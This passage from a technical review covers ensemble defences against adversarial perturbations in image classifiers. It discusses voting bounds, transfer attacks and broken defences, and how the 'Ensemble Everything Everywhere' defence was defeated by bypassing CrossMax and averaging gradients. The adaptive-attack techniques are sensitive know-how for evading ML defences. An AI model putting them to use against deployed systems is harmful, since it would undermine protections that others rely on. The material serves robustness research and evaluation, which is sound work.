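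The second term is small only if y′ has the lowest score. Suppose the scores are 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", and the correct label is "cat". The first term is 0.32, but with "dog" as the wrong label the second is 4.02. Lowering the score for "dog" to 0 reduces the second term to 0.70. The margin loss therefore keeps pushing down a wrong label's score when it is close to the correct label's, even after the ordinary loss has almost stopped doing so. Training averages the second term over all the wrong labels, which adds less than 5% to the running time.

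Zhang and colleagues added this term to five existing adversarial training methods for a single large network. Under AutoAttack, it raised accuracy from 50.1% to 52.1% for standard adversarial training and from 53.7% to 54.7% for the strongest of the five methods. The smallest gain was 0.2 percentage points, for GAIR.

For the 18-layer network used in boosting, the paper's main results show that the margin loss raises accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.0% to 51.9%. This 0.9-point gain is nearly as large as MRBoost's 1.1-point lead over the earlier boosting method, so the loss function may account for most of that lead. However, a later comparison in the same paper is inconsistent with these results. It lists the margin loss at 82.1% without an attack and 51.0% with one, exactly the accuracies that the main results list for the ordinary loss. If the later figures are right, the margin loss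 did not improve this network's accuracy.

### Whether voters fail independently

The theorem on independent failures in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* concerns models that are almost equally accurate. For k voters that each fail on a perturbed input with probability at most p < 1/2, it limits the majority's chance of failure to

( 2√(p(1 − p)) )^k.

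With p = 20%, this is 0.8^k. For 51 voters it comes to about one in 90,000.

A second theorem in the same work allows the failures to be correlated. If the correlation between any two voters is at most ρ, the bound no longer tends to zero as voters are added. It tends to

p(1 − p)ρ / ( p(1 − p)ρ + (1/2 − p)² ).

With p = 20% and ρ = 0.2, the limit is 26%. This is higher than a single voter's 20% failure rate, so the theorem does not guarantee any gain from voting, however many voters there are. It can guarantee a gain only if ρ is below about 0.14. The bound is loose, and a real vote may do better. But correlation can also impose a minimum failure rate on a real vote. If 10% of images have a perturbation that fools every voter and the adversary uses it, the vote fails on at least 10% of images, whatever its size.

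Both theorems assume a fixed perturbation for each input, but an adversary can choose among many. This choice helps the adversary even if the voters share no weakness. If eleven voters each fail independently on 20% of perturbations, the majority fails on only 1.2%. But if the adversary can try 100 perturbations of an image, with unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one fools the majority is 69%. With 300 it is 97%. An attack such as PGD searches far more efficiently than this.

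Experiments show that neural networks share weaknesses. In the 2018 tests by Grefenstette and colleagues, perturbations made to fool two other networks cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 26%. If the networks failed independently, such perturbations would harm a third network little more than random noise does. Voting did not help, since accuracy on the same images was 22% for an ensemble of two ordinary networks and 24% for an ensemble of four.

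The adversarially trained networks kept at least 81% accuracy on these images, but this protection depends on the kind of training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that an early form of adversarial training left networks vulnerable to perturbations computed on undefended ones. Despite its name, the method it proposed in response trains a single network, using perturbations taken from several others.

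*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied the same problem for combinations of defences. The researchers took three detectors, which try to recognise and reject perturbed images, and made perturbations that evade one detector at a time. The table, which names each detector after its first author, shows how often those perturbations also evaded the other detectors on CIFAR-10.

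| Perturbations made against | Evaded Gong | Evaded Metzen | Evaded Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Perturbations made against the weakest detector seldom transferred to the other two. But an attacker does not have to rely on transfer. He et al. attacked all three detectors together and succeeded with an average ℓ2 change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for a network with no detector.

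He and colleagues also attacked a voting ensemble called specialists+1. Its generalist network chooses among all ten MNIST digits, and each specialist chooses among a subset of them. The ensemble's inventors assumed that no perturbation could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists simultaneously. For each image, He and colleagues picked a wrong label at random and looked for the smallest change that lowers the sum of the networks' losses for that label. For every image they tried, they found a change that made all the relevant networks predict the wrong label.

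The average change was 2.50, 81% larger than the 1.38 for a single network. The ensemble therefore gave some protection, although He and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible. Part of the increase may come from a harder task, because the single-network attack appears to have needed only to reach any wrong label, whereas the ensemble attack had to make every network vote for a particular label.

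Diversity among models can still be useful. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves that a second model's error on attacked inputs can differ from the first model's by at most the share of those inputs on which the two disagree. In its experiments with small decision trees, perturbations made for the most accurate tree did less harm to trees whose predictions differed more from that tree's. The paper recommends switching to a different tree after detecting an attack. This is a weaker requirement than robustness of a fixed vote, because the attacker in these experiments had targeted a tree no longer in use.

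### Defences that weakened under better attacks

Several methods published around 2019 train the voters together, with a penalty that makes them differ. Zhang and colleagues cite one of these, by Pang and colleagues, and note that Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that a number of such defences were weak. Penalising similar outputs does not prevent a single perturbation from making several voters wrong, and it can make such a perturbation harder to find for an attack that runs for only a few steps. The smoothed ensembles of Yang and colleagues also use diversity penalties, but their gains are in certified accuracy, which a stronger attack cannot lower.

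Another 2019 defence used error-correcting output codes. Each voter learns to distinguish two groups of labels, so that each label has its own pattern of answers across the voters. The ensemble outputs the label whose pattern is closest to the voters' actual answers. If any two patterns differ in at least five places, two wrong voters cannot change the result. Tramèr and colleagues broke this defence as well. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) rebuilt it with completely separate networks as voters, because a perturbation that affects a shared layer affects every network that uses it. Under adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, the rebuilt ensembles were more robust than ordinary ensembles that average their networks' outputs, although this result again depends on the attacks used.

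In some ensembles, each network receives a differently transformed copy of the image. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) designed adaptive attacks against this defence and concluded that it is less robust than expected.

### A randomised pair of networks

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed a boosting-inspired defence with two networks. The first is adversarially trained, and the second is trained normally on the perturbed images that fool the first. The classifier picks one of the two at random for each input. Zhang and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with nine-layer networks. Its accuracy was 60.7% under the attack from the original work, but 37.4% under Zhang and colleagues' own attack, lower than the 45.1% of a single adversarially trained network.

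The original attack averaged the two networks' raw scores, although the classifier never does this. Suppose there are two labels, and on some image the correct label leads by 10 in network A and by 1 in network B. One perturbation lowers A's lead to 4, and another lowers B's lead to −1. The first changes the average score more but causes no errors, while the second makes the classifier wrong whenever it picks B.

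Zhang and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities instead. The first perturbation lowers A's probability for the correct label only from 0.99995 to 0.98, while the second lowers B's from 0.73 to 0.27. An attack on the average probability therefore uses the second.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's bound for randomised ensembles gives another reason to doubt the original figure. Judging by the single adversarially trained network, the first network's robust risk is probably at least 55%. The second was never trained against perturbations aimed at itself, so its robust risk is probably close to 100%. Under the bound, no choice of weights can then bring the ensemble's robust risk below about 50%. If these estimates are right, the ensemble could not have reached a robust accuracy of 60.7%.

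### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

A defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan published in 2024 under this name builds an ensemble inside one network. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise and other distortions, and feeds them all to the network. Separate classifiers read the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores in three steps:

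1. Shift each classifier's scores so that its top label has a score of 0.
2. Shift each label's scores so that the highest score any classifier gives it is 0.
3. Give each label its third-highest remaining score.

The last step prevents one or two very confident classifiers from deciding the result.

The defence looked promising because it classified about 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and did well under AutoAttack. It needed no adversarial training and only one forward pass per prediction. When its inventors started from a blank image and optimised it without limit towards a label such as "cat", cat features appeared. Robust networks often behave this way, so the result suggested that gradient attacks were working properly.

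Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that they were not. The random distortions made the loss vary sharply between neighbouring images, so a single gradient did little to help locate harmful perturbations. CrossMax also hindered attacks. This problem, called gradient masking, hides harmful perturbations without removing them.

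A simple test would have revealed that the original attack was too weak. The test is to retrain the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have a harmful perturbation nearby, then run the attack that the defence survived. An adequate attack should find nearly all of these perturbations, but the original one found only 60%.

For their own attack, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, found perturbations that fooled this simpler version, and tested them on the real defence. They also averaged each gradient over many random draws. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 on 100 test images from each dataset, averaged over ten runs. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Each PGD row includes the changes in the rows above it.

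| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made for the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

All these techniques were already known. AutoAttack failed here because it is a fixed suite of attacks that is not tailored to a particular defence. The cat-like images were poor evidence of robustness, since the defence still produces them.

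The figures are for models trained with the publicly released code. The original work reported a higher figure on CIFAR-10, 72%, and still higher figures with adversarial training, but it used larger models that have not been released or given the same test.

The first version of the re-evaluation reported near-zero accuracy, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that its perturbations were too large. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited each round's change to 8/255, but measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change was about 31/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20. The evaluators acknowledged the mistake, and the table above comes from their corrected version.

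Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, which combines classifiers from all 54 layers of the network, within the 8/255 limit. In a preliminary result, this version kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, whereas the corrected attack left 13.6%. Both figures are far below the original 48%, and they do not contradict each other because the models and attacks differ.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience a house that the model took for a road and a sea that it took for a mountain. Most people made the same mistakes as the model when given a short list of labels. Two images and a restricted choice are weak evidence, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked like recognisable things. But if the effect is common, part of the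 measured robust error comes from images whose correct label is no longer clear.

The mistake in the first re-evaluation was easy to confirm, because anyone with the perturbed images can measure their distance from the originals. For the corrected version, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues saved every perturbed image and tested it against the defence with a separate program.
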